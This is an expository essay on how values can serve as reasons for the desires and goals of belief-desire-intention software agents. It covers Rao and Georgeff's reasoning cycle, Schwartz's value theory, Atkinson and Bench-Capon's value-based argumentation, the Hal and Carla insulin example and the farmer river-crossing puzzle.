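# Values as reasons for desires and goals in belief-desire-intention agents

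## Beliefs, desires, intentions, and the question of why an agent wants what it wants

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason* (2024) describes it as a general human capacity to settle what to do by reflection, and adds that such reflection itself moves people to act. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is both an account of this kind of reasoning and a family of designs for software agents, which are programs that sense their surroundings and act on them without step-by-step instructions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the states of affairs it wants, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

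In the belief-desire-intention model, an agent's desires help to explain its intentions, but nothing explains the desires. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain desires using values, which are abstract standards, such as security or equality, by which people judge states, goals or actions as better or worse. One proposal is that values are the reasons for desires. How much values could add to the model depends on what it can already do without them.

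### Intention as commitment

The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013; first presented in 1991) reports Bratman's view that an intention is a plan of action the agent is committed to achieving, and that it plays a role in reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot. Most philosophical accounts of the time instead treated an intention as a combination of beliefs and desires, so that intending to take the train meant wanting to be in town and believing that the train goes there.

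The argument starts from the fact that people, unlike ideal agents, cannot weigh every alternative afresh at every moment, and the world changes while they think. Commitment saves them effort in two ways. A prior intention sets the next problem, since someone who intends to fly on Friday must now work out how to reach the airport. It also rules out options. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, gives the case of someone who would like to take a nap but intends to catch a plane, and so cannot take the nap. Merely wanting to catch the plane would not have ruled out the nap, because people can want things that exclude each other. Commitment becomes a disadvantage if the agent never re-examines the plan, so Bratman balanced it against a readiness to reconsider.

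### The reasoning cycle

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, turned this philosophy into logic and then into working systems. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) justifies the three components on engineering grounds. A system needs beliefs to store what it has learned, because it senses only part of its environment at a time. A belief may be just a variable or a database entry. The system also needs desires, which are information about its objectives and their priorities. Finally, it needs intentions to record what it has decided, because recalculating at every step is too slow and never recalculating is too risky.

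Their interpreter runs these components in a loop. Suppose that Nina, standing in for the program, wants a stronger lock on her front door. A neighbour mentions that the hardware shop stocks good locks and that a locksmith has set up in the next street. Nina compares this event with her plan library, which is her stock of ready-made plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition that must hold before she can use it, and a body of actions and subgoals. Two plans fit, so her options are to buy a lock and fit it herself or to book the locksmith.

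Next, Nina deliberates. The locksmith works only in the mornings, when she has already committed to being at the office, and this earlier intention rules him out. She adopts the shop plan, which makes it an intention, and carries out its first step by walking there. Then she takes in new events and finds the shop shut for the week. At the end of the cycle, she drops whatever she has achieved and whatever has become impossible. She therefore drops the intention to buy the lock today but keeps the desire for a lock, and the loop begins again.

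The designer can choose how firmly an agent holds to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff's "blindly committed" agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" agent does so when either its beliefs or its desires change.

### What the cycle leaves out

The loop explains why Nina walked to the shop. She intended to buy a lock because she wanted one and believed that the shop sold them. The loop does not explain why she wants a lock. The clearing-up step removes a desire only when the agent has fulfilled it or when it cannot be fulfilled, never because it was not worth having. Rao and Georgeff write that the agent "has no direct control over its beliefs and desires", which is why they attach commitment to intentions alone. Even their open-minded agent only reacts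 to a change of desire that comes from somewhere else.

Assigning numbers to outcomes does not explain why an agent wants them. In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff model the future as a tree in which each path is one way things could go. A payoff function ρ assigns real numbers to certain paths, and the statement PAYOFF(ψ) ≥ α is true when ρ gives at least α to every path on which ψ holds, in all the worlds that the agent has as goals. The agent then combines payoffs with probabilities and keeps the best paths as intentions. Their example is Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who may defend his seat, run for the Senate or retire. Losing the Senate race is worth 100 to him, keeping the House seat 200 and winning the Senate seat 300. Phil believes he could retire, but retirement is missing from his goals because he does not seriously consider it. The formalism takes the payoffs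 as inputs and has no place for the questions of why a Senate seat should be worth 300 or whether Phil ought to think harder about retiring.

This was hardly a defect in the systems that Rao and Georgeff had in mind. Their main application, OASIS, was an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport, with one agent for each arriving aircraft. An aircraft agent "desires" the flight paths that end at its assigned arrival time, and whether that time is a good one is a question for people at the airport. Thomason finds the same division of labour in research on automated planning generally, where goals come with the problem and the planner never discards one as unworthy. People constantly discard goals for this reason. His example is a traveller who finds a long-awaited trip too expensive and cuts some of the places he wanted to see. Rao and Georgeff claimed that an agent needs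 beliefs, desires and intentions, but expressly did not claim that these are enough.

Authors also disagree about whether "desire" and "goal" mean the same thing. Rao and Georgeff distinguish them in a 1995 footnote, where they say that an agent may have many desires at once and that these may be incompatible, unlike goals as the AI literature usually defines them. Yet the logic in the same paper requires desires to be consistent, and their 1991 paper uses an operator called GOAL where the 1995 paper uses desire. Thomason distinguishes "wishes", which may clash with beliefs and with each other, from "wants", the wishes that survive as practical goals. From here on, a desire is any state the agent wants, whether or not it pursues it, and a goal is either a desire it has adopted for pursuit or a state someone has assigned to it.

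### Reasons that motivate and reasons that justify

Someone who asks why Nina wants a lock may be asking what led her to want one, which is her motivating reason, or what counts in favour of wanting one, which is a justifying reason. Most philosophers call justifying reasons "normative".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses a tax on sugary drinks to illustrate the difference between justifying and motivating reasons. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and it may also be her own reason for doing so. If she is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, the justifying reason still exists, but it isn't what motivated her. In a case from Parfit (1997), someone jumps into a canal without noticing that it has frozen over. His belief gives him a motivating reason to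 jump, but he has no justifying reason to do so, and he has a good reason not to that he doesn't know about.

The examples of the minister and the jumper concern actions, but the distinction applies to desires too. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action describes Galahad, who hates Paraguayans and sticks pins in their flag because an acquaintance has persuaded him that this will destroy them. His reasons fully explain the act but do not justify it at all. A BDI agent with Galahad's beliefs and desires would run through its cycle normally. The fault that matters is in the desire, because if better information corrected the agent's belief about the pins, it would look for a more effective way to destroy Paraguayans, which would be worse.

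Philosophers disagree about whether a desire needs a justification from outside. On a simple desire-based view, a fact is a reason for you to act if it helps to explain how acting would get you something you desire. For example, if Ronnie wants to dance, then learning that people will dance at tonight's party gives him a reason to attend. If this view is right, the BDI model lacks very little, since there is nothing beyond desires to justify them. However, the view has trouble with moral reasons, which seem to bind people whatever they want. On a value-based view, a fact is a reason if it explains how acting would achieve something valuable, so it makes sense to ask whether a desire aims at anything valuable. Defenders of this view must explain how seeing that something is valuable motivates anyone to act, which is easy to explain on a desire-based view.

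It is also easy to design an agent that includes reasons, but of the wrong kind. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) constructed a formal vocabulary for the mental states of BDI agents. They required that it could be used to answer, among other questions, which beliefs motivated a desire and which justifications support a mental state. But they define a justification as the evidence or rationale that gave rise to the state. This definition concerns only the state's origin, so the profits of the minister's husband would count as a justification for her wish to tax sugar.

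### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Much work on value-guided agents takes its account of what values are, and which ones people hold, from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. "Goal" is broader here than in the BDI model, since it includes things a person never finishes pursuing, such as security. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

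Schwartz derives ten types of value from three requirements he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and smooth running of groups. He arranges the types in a circle. The table lists them in order around the circle, so the type in the last row is next to the type in the first.

| Value type | Central aim | Some of the values in it |
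|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Helpfulness, honesty |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others | Politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Humility, devoutness |
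| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | National security, social order |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambition, capability |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | A varied life, daring |

Neighbouring value types share a motive. Security is next to conformity and tradition, which also protect the existing order, and next to power, which also guards against uncertainty through control. Opposite types tend to conflict in action. For example, seeking novelty often means breaking with custom. The circle can be summarised as two broad oppositions. Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition, while universalism and benevolence oppose power and achievement.

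Equality, as part of universalism, therefore conflicts mainly with power and achievement, while security conflicts mainly with self-direction and stimulation. Equality and security are not direct opposites, but they can still favor different choices on a particular question. To show how to make predictions from the circle, Schwartz supposes in *Basic Human Values* that voting for a left-wing party is associated most strongly with universalism and least with security.

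On this theory, people share the same circle of values but differ in how they order those values by importance. Schwartz (2022) adds that values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions until an action has conflicting implications for several values a person cherishes. The order also need not be a strict ranking. In the 1994 survey, Schwartz had respondents rate 56 values one at a time, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance), partly because ranking would have forced them to separate values that they held equally important or felt unable to compare. A designer who gives an agent a complete ranking of its values therefore assumes more about how values are ordered than Schwartz's survey required of its respondents.

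The evidence for the circle is broad. By 1994 it covered 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students, and Schwartz limited the test to contemporary literate cultures. The division into ten types is less secure. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum and draws the borders between types for convenience. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the same circle into 19 values, and the working paper *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* has a version with 15, in which social equality and societal security each become a separate value.

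Schwartz observes that people use values to judge and justify what they do, and that values can also motivate them, so a value may figure in both justifying and motivating reasons. These observations describe people's psychology and don't show that their justifications are good. For example, people may appeal to security to defend a desire even if security is not a good reason for it.

Still, adding security as a value takes the explanation of Nina's lock one step further back than the BDI cycle could. Authors who take that step disagree about whether a value justifies a desire that she already has, produces the desire, or only ranks it against her others. They also disagree about what gives a value its content, since an agent cannot act on "security" until something determines which states of the world are more secure than others. Finally, they disagree about who or what settles a conflict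 between values. Suppose Nina's housing association can pay either for new locks on the ground floor or for a ramp that lets every tenant use the front entrance. Security is a reason to choose the locks, and equality is a reason to choose the ramp. The decision might depend on Nina's own ordering of the two values, a rule that someone has set for her, or a joint choice by the tenants.

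## Values as the reasons behind desires

In 2005, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, three computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, proposed that a BDI agent should have values that serve as reasons for its desires. The agent they designed in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions* can propose an action, answer objections to it and form an intention that fits what it considers important. Under their proposal, Nina's desire for a new lock would come with a reason, which her neighbours could dispute. The proposal builds on a pattern of argument that the philosopher Douglas Walton described in 1996.

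### Walton's scheme and its ambiguous "goal"

In Walton's pattern, an agent has a goal G, doing A is enough to bring G about, and so the agent ought to do A. Walton calls such a pattern an argument scheme, and its conclusion stands only until someone raises a good objection. He attached four standard objections, or critical questions, to this scheme: whether there is another way to bring about G, whether the agent can do A, whether it has other goals that matter, and whether A has other consequences that matter.

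Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to make practical reasoning work more like a proof. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) takes an example from Anthony Kenny: I am to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get me there, so I'll catch the 2.30. Someone can accept both premises and still reasonably reject the conclusion, because there may be a better way to travel or something better to do than go to London, or catching the train may have some bad effect. John Searle considered having the agent do whatever is best "all things considered", but this didn't satisfy him. No agent can consider all things, and people often discover what they think best only by reasoning about what to do. Walton's scheme handles this by letting the agent act on a presumption and deal with objections as they come up.

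Atkinson and her co-authors objected to the word "goal". Suppose that someone in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave London for Australia, and decides to take the 1.30 train. He could explain the decision in three ways:

- He wants to be in London before 4.30. The alternatives are then other ways of getting to London, such as driving.
- He wants to see his friend. He could then skip London and meet him at Heathrow Airport.
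- Friendship requires him to say goodbye. A telephone call and an apology might then be enough.

Each answer could serve as G in Walton's scheme, but the answer to Walton's question about alternatives depends on which one is used. Walton designed his schemes for analysing arguments in ordinary language, where the formulation need not be very rigorous, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge in *Argumentation Schemes*. The ambiguity matters more to a programmer, who has to decide what the agent should search for when its first plan fails.

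Atkinson and colleagues argue that friendship is not just a higher-level goal, because two people can agree on a goal but want it for very different reasons. *Value-based Argumentation*, a later overview by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, adds that an agent needs values to compare its options. If someone points out a second way of reaching the goal G, Walton's scheme provides no basis for calling it better or worse than the first.

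### The extended scheme

The Liverpool scheme therefore splits Walton's goal into three parts and makes the starting situation explicit. In circumstances R, the agent should perform action A, which will lead to new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V. Here is Nina's argument for the lock in this form.

| Element | Nina's case |
|---|---|
| Circumstances (R) | The lock on the front door is old and easy to force |
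| Action (A) | Buy a new lock and fit it |
| New circumstances (S) | The door has a new lock, and Nina has less money |
| Goal (G) | The door is hard to force |
| Value (V) | Security |

The new circumstances include everything the action brings about, whether or not Nina wants it, and the goal is the part she wants.

A longer scheme has more places where someone can object. *Generating Intentions Through Argumentation* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2005), a two-page companion paper, lists sixteen critical questions. The table groups them by what it would take to settle each one, following Atkinson's doctoral thesis, *What Should We Do?* (2005).

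| What settles the question | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| What is true | Are the circumstances as the agent believes (1)? Does the action have the stated consequences (2)? Does the goal promote the value (4)? Is the action possible (12)? |
| What is best | Is there another way to get the same consequences (5), the same goal (6) or the same value (7)? Does a side effect demote this value (8) or another (9)? Does the action promote another value (10), or rule out an action that would (11)? |
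| How the parties represent the problem | Do the consequences include the goal (3)? Are the circumstances (13), the consequences (14) and the goal (15) possible as described? Is the value a legitimate one (16)? |

Atkinson recommends settling questions of truth and representation first, because rational people can disagree only about what is best. She compares this to government, where advisers establish the facts and ministers then choose according to their values.

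The formal paper uses only questions 1 to 11. It omits the disputes about representation because these rarely come up in common applications. This leaves out question 16, the only one that challenges the value itself.

### How the agent stores its reasons

Each agent J has four stores, for its beliefs about the world, about actions, about its desires and about its values.

- A belief about the world is a triple ⟨p, cert, t⟩, made up of a proposition, a degree of certainty and a time. Certainty runs from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no opinion) to 1 (definitely true).
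- A belief about an action is a triple ⟨α, Pre, Post⟩. The action α can be a single step or a whole plan from the plan library. Pre lists what must hold beforehand, with a threshold of certainty for each item, and Post lists the results.
- A desire is a pair ⟨d, Cond⟩, where Cond lists the conditions under which d is satisfied, again with thresholds. The definition ties desires to the plan library, because an agent's desires are the post-conditions of its plans.
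- A value is a triple ⟨v, d, prom⟩. The number prom, from −1 to 1, is the degree to which satisfying the desire d promotes the value v.

Values, the authors write, give "the reasons as to why the agent wants to achieve the desire".

The thresholds allow for two standards of belief. Suppose Nina's plan requires the shop to be open, with a threshold of 0.6. If her certainty is 0.8, it meets the stronger standard, and she counts the condition as satisfied. If her certainty is only 0.2, she may still assume the condition is satisfied, because for a positive threshold the weaker standard requires only that her certainty not be below zero. The authors included the weaker standard because agents rarely know everything they need to and often have to act on assumptions.

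Nina has a presumptive argument for an action when she can at least assume its preconditions, she expects it to satisfy some desire d, and her values include a triple ⟨v, d, prom⟩ with prom above zero. Her values include ⟨security, door hard to force, 0.7⟩, so she has an argument for buying the lock. If they included no such triple, she would have no argument for buying it, even if she had the desire and a plan that would satisfy it.

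An attack on the argument depends on what the attacker believes, so disagreement needs no separate mechanism. A neighbour can make attack 4, which comes from question 4, if the number in his own triple for security and the lock is zero or less. He can make attack 9 if he believes the action will also satisfy another desire that demotes a different value.

### From arguments to intentions

The agent now has arguments for and against various actions and must choose an action. A standard BDI agent generates options and then filters them, typically with a utility function the designer fixed in advance. The Liverpool agent instead filters its options with a graph of arguments and the attacks between them.

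The graph comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 defined an argumentation framework as a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is the relation of which argument attacks which. Dung ignored the content of the arguments and asked which of them a reasonable person could accept together. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if its members between them attack all of that argument's attackers. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible, and an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains is a preferred extension.

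If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, Dung's framework has two preferred extensions, with one argument in each, and provides no reason for choosing between them. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, found such a reason in the work of the philosopher Chaïm Perelman. Perelman observed that people often disagree about a decision without making any mistake of logic or calculation. Whether an argument succeeds depends partly on its audience, and audiences rank values differently. In Bench-Capon's example, some people want to raise taxes to promote equality and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. If both sides agree about the effects and regard both values as good, only a preference between the values can decide the matter.

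A value-based argumentation framework therefore has three further parts: a set of values V, a function val that assigns a value to each argument, and a set P of audiences. Each audience is an ordering of the values. An attack no longer has to succeed:

A defeats B for audience *a* if and only if A attacks B and *a* does not prefer val(B) to val(A).

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the rule with Sarah, who can't go on holiday if she buys a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if Sarah prefers the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep driving her old car. For Jeremy, who loves cars, the same attack succeeds. An attack always succeeds when both arguments serve the same value or the audience has no preference between their values.

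One can find the preferred extension for one audience by deleting the attacks that fail, accepting every argument with no attacker left, removing the arguments that these defeat, and repeating. Bench-Capon proves that this produces exactly one non-empty answer if the graph has no cycle of attacks in which every argument serves the same value. He also treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because someone who could rank life above the facts could indulge in wishful thinking.

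Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, regardless of how each audience ranks the values, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. In a 2002 version of the paper with the same title, Bench-Capon connects objective acceptability to Perelman's "universal audience", everyone who understands the reasons. Even people with opposed values should accept some arguments.

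Atkinson and her co-authors then make the preferred extension the agent's intentions. The extension is a set of arguments, some of which are only about facts, so they presumably mean that the agent intends the actions its accepted arguments support.

### Hal and Carla

Their worked example is a moral dilemma that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman discussed and George Christie took up. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla has insulin in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to go in. The dilemma is whether he may break in and take it.

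The story involves two values, respect for life and respect for property. Hal being alive and Carla being alive both promote life, and Carla's property being intact promotes property. The opposite of each state demotes the same value. In the formalism, all six states are "desires", even Hal's death, which nobody in the story wants. The formalism includes the unwanted states because an agent detects a harmful side effect by checking whether an action satisfies a desire that demotes some value.

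Hal first argues (A1) that he should break into Carla's house and take some insulin, because he has none and will die without it, and taking it would promote the value of life.

Carla can make attack 9 with A2 because she expects a loss to her property. Hal should not take the insulin because it belongs to her, and leaving it alone promotes the value of property.

She also doesn't know whether she would have any insulin left. Under the weaker standard of belief, having no opinion is enough for her to assume the worst, so she can use A3 to make attack 8. Taking the insulin would threaten her life and so demote the value of life. A3 serves the same value as A1, so its attack succeeds for every audience. At this stage nobody should accept A1, not even people who put life first.

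Two factual arguments defeat A3. A4 is the objection that Carla is only assuming she would be left without insulin, and A5 is Hal's stronger reply that he knows she has plenty. Both have the value "truth", which ranks above life, so either would be enough on its own. It is uncomfortable that A4 is enough, because it establishes only that nobody has shown that Carla is in danger, and many people would think that an unresolved risk to her life should still count against the break-in.

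That leaves the conflict between A1 and A2. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Hal may take the insulin if life ranks above property and may not if property ranks above life. In their graph, A2 attacks A1, but A1 does not attack A2. They note in a footnote that A1 could have attacked A2 if the debate had begun with A2. Adding this second attack changes the extensions.

| Attacks in the graph | Life above property | Property above life |
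|---|---|---|
| A2 attacks A1 | A1, A2, A4, A5 | A2, A4, A5 |
| A1 and A2 attack each other | A1, A4, A5 | A2, A4, A5 |
| Either of these, with A6 attacking A2 | A1, A4, A5, A6 | A1, A4, A5, A6 |

In the top row, an audience that puts life first can ignore A2's attack on A1, but it also accepts A2 because nothing attacks A2. An agent that turned both arguments into intentions would intend both to take the insulin and to leave it alone. When each argument attacks the other, A1 defeats A2 and the contradiction disappears. The paper's result therefore holds for A1 without the footnote, but an agent needs A1's attack on A2 to form a coherent set of intentions.

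The problem seems to have arisen when the example was adapted. In Bench-Capon's original version, the conclusion of the property argument is only that infringing someone's property rights is wrong, whereas A2 ends in an instruction to Hal. A person can accept the original conclusion and still think that Hal should take the insulin, since a moral consideration can remain sound when something else outweighs it.

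The footnote's choice of attack 10 for A1 is also odd. Atkinson and colleagues (2006) describe this attack as agreeing that the agent should perform the action, but for different reasons. Hal does not agree that he should leave the insulin alone. Attack 11 would fit better, because leaving the insulin rules out taking it, and taking it would promote life.

The last argument, A6, is that Hal should compensate Carla by replacing the insulin he takes, which promotes property. A6 attacks A2 and promotes the same value as A2, so the attack succeeds for every audience. A1 and A6 are now acceptable under both value orders, so Hal may take the insulin but must replace it. This result is the strongest support for the proposal, because two people who rank life and property in opposite ways endorse the same course of action without giving up a value or changing its rank.

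The agreement lasts only until someone objects to A6. The 2005 paper credits the idea of compensation to Christie, but Bench-Capon had attributed it to Coleman and reported that Christie opposed insisting on it. Christie argued that Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, since no one should die because they are poor, and so he should have no duty to pay even if he could. This argument promotes the value of life and attacks the demand for compensation. Once it is added to the graph, only an audience that puts property first requires Hal to pay, though both audiences still let him take the insulin.

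### Which kind of reason a value provides

The definition of a value seems to describe a motivating reason, since it concerns why the agent wants something. But in the companion paper, Atkinson and colleagues write that values "provide justifications for the agent's choice of intentions". That is a different claim, and the formalism fits it much better.

A triple such as ⟨security, door hard to force, 0.7⟩ contains no information about how Nina came to want the lock. None of the sixteen critical questions is about whether the value she cites motivated her. The corrupt finance minister, who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company, could defend the tax by citing children's health and answer all sixteen well, because the tax does serve health. Bench-Capon notes that a speaker may have to use an argument he doesn't find persuasive, because its success depends on how the audience ranks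 values. A reason offered in this way is meant to justify the action to others and need not be the speaker's motive.

Whether the triple justifies the desire depends on the value. Galahad, who wanted to destroy Paraguayans, could have a triple in which their destruction promotes national purity to degree 0.9. He would then have a presumptive argument for any plan he expected to work. His critics could reply that the plan demotes life, but an audience that ranked purity above life would still accept the plan.

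Question 16, whether the value is legitimate, is the obvious answer to Galahad, but it has very little force as these papers treat it. In the 2006 paper, the corresponding attack is that the value does not belong to the set Values, so any value on the list is legitimate. Atkinson classes the dispute as one about representation, which the parties should ordinarily resolve by agreeing on their language and concepts before they start. Bench-Capon assumes from the outset that everyone involved accepts the values being used, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard choosing the relevant values as part of formulating the problem.

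This division is reasonable for Hal and Carla, who both care about life and property and disagree only about which matters more. Showing that a desire serves a shared value justifies it to them. But the argument for Galahad's desire justifies it only to people who already accept purity as a value, and it doesn't address whether they should.

### Degrees of promotion

The number in a value triple matters less than it appears to, because the conditions for an argument and for the attacks depend only on whether prom is above zero, below zero, or at most zero. After that, the framework uses the audience's ranking of values and not the number.

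Suppose Hal could enter Carla's house with a spare key, which demotes property by 0.1, or by burning down her front door, which demotes it by 0.9. Attack 9 applies in the same way to both plans, so an audience that puts life first has to ignore it in both cases, and one that puts property first has to uphold it in both. Most people would want to distinguish between the two plans.

Choices within a single value are harder still. Suppose Nina can fit a door chain, which promotes security by 0.2, or a deadbolt, which promotes it by 0.9. Because each is an alternative way of promoting security, the argument for one can attack the argument for the other. Both attacks succeed because the value is the same, so there are two preferred extensions and no basis for choosing the deadbolt. There is nothing wrong with Nina's reasoning, although Bench-Capon thought such single-value cycles were a sign of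 flawed reasoning and excluded them to guarantee a unique answer.

Atkinson and colleagues had already applied the method to medicine, law and politics, and reported that they needed to model how far each value was promoted in the political case, a debate about a government's justification for a proposed action. Atkinson's thesis also has sections on degrees of promotion and on the strength of arguments. But the 2006 paper replaces the number with one of three signs, +, = or −. Signs suit a mechanism that the paper describes as qualitative, and a designer can usually tell that burning down a door is bad for property without having to defend the figure of 0.9. In later work on a puzzle about a farmer crossing a river, Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent a smaller setback to progress as a separate value with a lower rank. This works for one puzzle, but a designer who did it regularly would need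 a new value for every difference in degree.

### The link between a value and a desire

The agent can use its beliefs about a desire's conditions to work out whether an action will satisfy the desire, but it cannot work out whether satisfying the desire promotes the value. The designer supplies the number that links the desire to the value, and nothing else stored in the agent supports that number.

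Suppose Nina's neighbour thinks new locks leave people no safer because they become careless about their windows. He can make attack 4, because he gives the lock zero for security and she gives it 0.7. Neither can argue further within the formalism. Atkinson treats this as a dispute about what is true and suggests empirical investigation, or an appeal to an authority that both sides accept. They could look up burglary figures if they agreed that security meant fewer burglaries, but those figures would not settle the matter if Nina meant feeling safe at night. They would first have to agree on what security consists of, which the triple does not specify. Later authors have tried to let agents argue about the link between value and desire.

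The triple also doesn't represent circumstances. A lock that is hard to force does little for Nina's security if the back window is broken, but the 0.7 in ⟨security, door hard to force, 0.7⟩ is the same whether or not the window is broken. The designer could define a different desire for each situation, but would then have to write many more triples by hand.

### Desires outside the plan library

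Nina might also want to live in a town without burglary. She has no plan that would bring this about, so under the 2005 definition it isn't one of her desires. Since a value triple must name a desire, she can't have a value-based reason for wanting it either. This is wrong, because security seems to be as good a reason for wanting a town without burglary as for wanting a lock, whether or not she can do anything about burglary in the town. It would also be strange if she gained a reason to want the safer town only when someone added a suitable plan to her library.

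The worked example applies this restriction loosely, since it lists Hal's death and Carla's death as desires although neither of them has a plan to die. The restriction also belongs only to the BDI version of the theory, which is itself meant to be independent of any implementation. In the 2006 formulation, goals are logical formulas about the state of the world, and a function assigns each goal a value and a sign whether or not any action would achieve it. In that version, Nina can have a reason to want a town without burglary even though she has no argument for doing something about it.

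Atkinson and colleagues also concede that, although practical reasoning is open-ended, an agent with a plan library can consider only the options it has been given, and its designer takes responsibility for what those options are. The designer of the BDI agent likewise decides which desires it can have and which values support them, and the agent reasons within those limits. In later work, Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead let an agent's values determine which states become its goals.

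## Values as the source of goals

In the 2005 design, Nina's desire for a lock came from her plan library, and her designer then attached a value to it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later reversed this order. Their newer agents derive their desires from values and a model of what each action would change. *Taking the Long View* (2014) states that "goals are goals because their achievement promotes values". In this design, Nina's designer does not need to list her desires, and the value that supports a desire also produces it.

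### States, joint actions and labelled moves

The newer agents reason over a map of possible situations, the action-based alternating transition system (AATS), which Wooldridge and van der Hoek had devised for studying rules in groups of agents. It has three main ingredients:

- A finite set Q of states, including a starting state q₀. Each state makes certain basic propositions true, such as "the window is broken".
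- A set of agents, each with its own actions. A function ρ gives the states in which each action is possible.
- Joint actions, which consist of one action by every agent at the same time. A function τ gives the state τ(q, j) that results when the agents perform the joint action j in state q.

"Joint" does not imply cooperation. If a farmer rows away while his chicken eats his seeds, that is one joint action.

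Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, added values to these transition systems. The usual version has a set V of values and a function δ: Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}. The function takes the current state, the next state and a value, and returns + if the transition promotes the value, − if it demotes the value and = if it does neither. An agent has a presumptive argument for playing its part in a joint action if the resulting transition promotes some value.

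The labels belong to moves between states because the same state can be an improvement for one person and a loss for another. Having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less than $100 before. Sometimes the states before and after a move are not enough to determine which values it promotes. In *Taking the Long View*, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. Whichever of them fishes, the pair ends up with fish, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore added a function ε that labels the joint action.

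### A farmer with no stated goal

An old puzzle shows how much an agent can do with these labels alone. A farmer is taking a chicken, a bag of seeds and a dog home from market. He has to cross a river in a boat that holds only him and one possession. If he leaves them unattended together, the chicken will eat the seeds and the dog will eat the chicken.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the farmer only values, whereas a conventional planner would receive the goal "everything on the right bank" and search for a sequence of moves that reaches it. The farmer's highest priority is to keep his chicken and his seeds. Progress ranks next. He promotes it by moving a possession to the right bank and demotes it by returning to an earlier state. Carrying a possession back from the right bank is a lesser setback and ranks lower. Friendship, which he promotes by travelling with his dog, ranks last.

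He then considers one move at a time. At the start, taking the dog would promote both progress and friendship, but the chicken would eat the seeds. If he took the seeds, he would lose the chicken, and doing nothing would repeat the same state. Only taking the chicken promotes a value without demoting a more important one.

| Crossing | The farmer's move | Why he makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the chicken over | It promotes progress, and the dog won't eat the seeds |
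| 2 | Rows back alone | Waiting, or taking the chicken back, would repeat a state |
| 3 | Takes the dog over | The dog and the seeds both promote progress, but the dog adds friendship |
| 4 | Brings the chicken back | Leaving it with the dog would lose it, and his other options repeat a state |
| 5 | Takes the seeds over | It promotes progress, and every other option demotes a value |
| 6 | Rows back alone | It is the only move that demotes nothing |
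| 7 | Takes the chicken over | It promotes progress, and they can all go home |

The farmer solves the puzzle without looking more than one move ahead. Friendship even determines that the dog goes over before the seeds, a choice that a search would leave open because either order solves the puzzle.

Still, the example involves a goal, because progress is defined by the right bank, the farmer's destination. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, say that he has an implicit goal of getting everything across. They distinguish between an agent that represents a goal and can accept a worse move now to reach it later, and one whose values merely happen to lead to a good outcome.

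The farmer's values also include much of the solution. At crossing 4 he has to bring the chicken back, and he prefers this to sitting on the bank only because carrying something back ranks as a smaller setback than repeating a state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon ranked it that way because a backward step to a new state might lead to a solution. Whether a move repeats a state depends on where the farmer has been, but δ takes only the current state and the next one, so the designer must either build the farmer's history into the states or decide in advance which moves count as going back.

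Without such help, an agent that chooses one move at a time can choose badly. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's chess example, a player can force a draw at once, play a safe line that keeps the draw available, or play an adventurous line that might win or lose. Judged by the next state alone, the draw saves time, the adventurous line brings excitement, and the safe line only wastes time. Looking one move further shows that the safe line wins if the opponent makes a mistake and carries no risk of losing. The player's values stayed the same, but he had to look further ahead to see which line best served them.

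### What the 2016 revision changed

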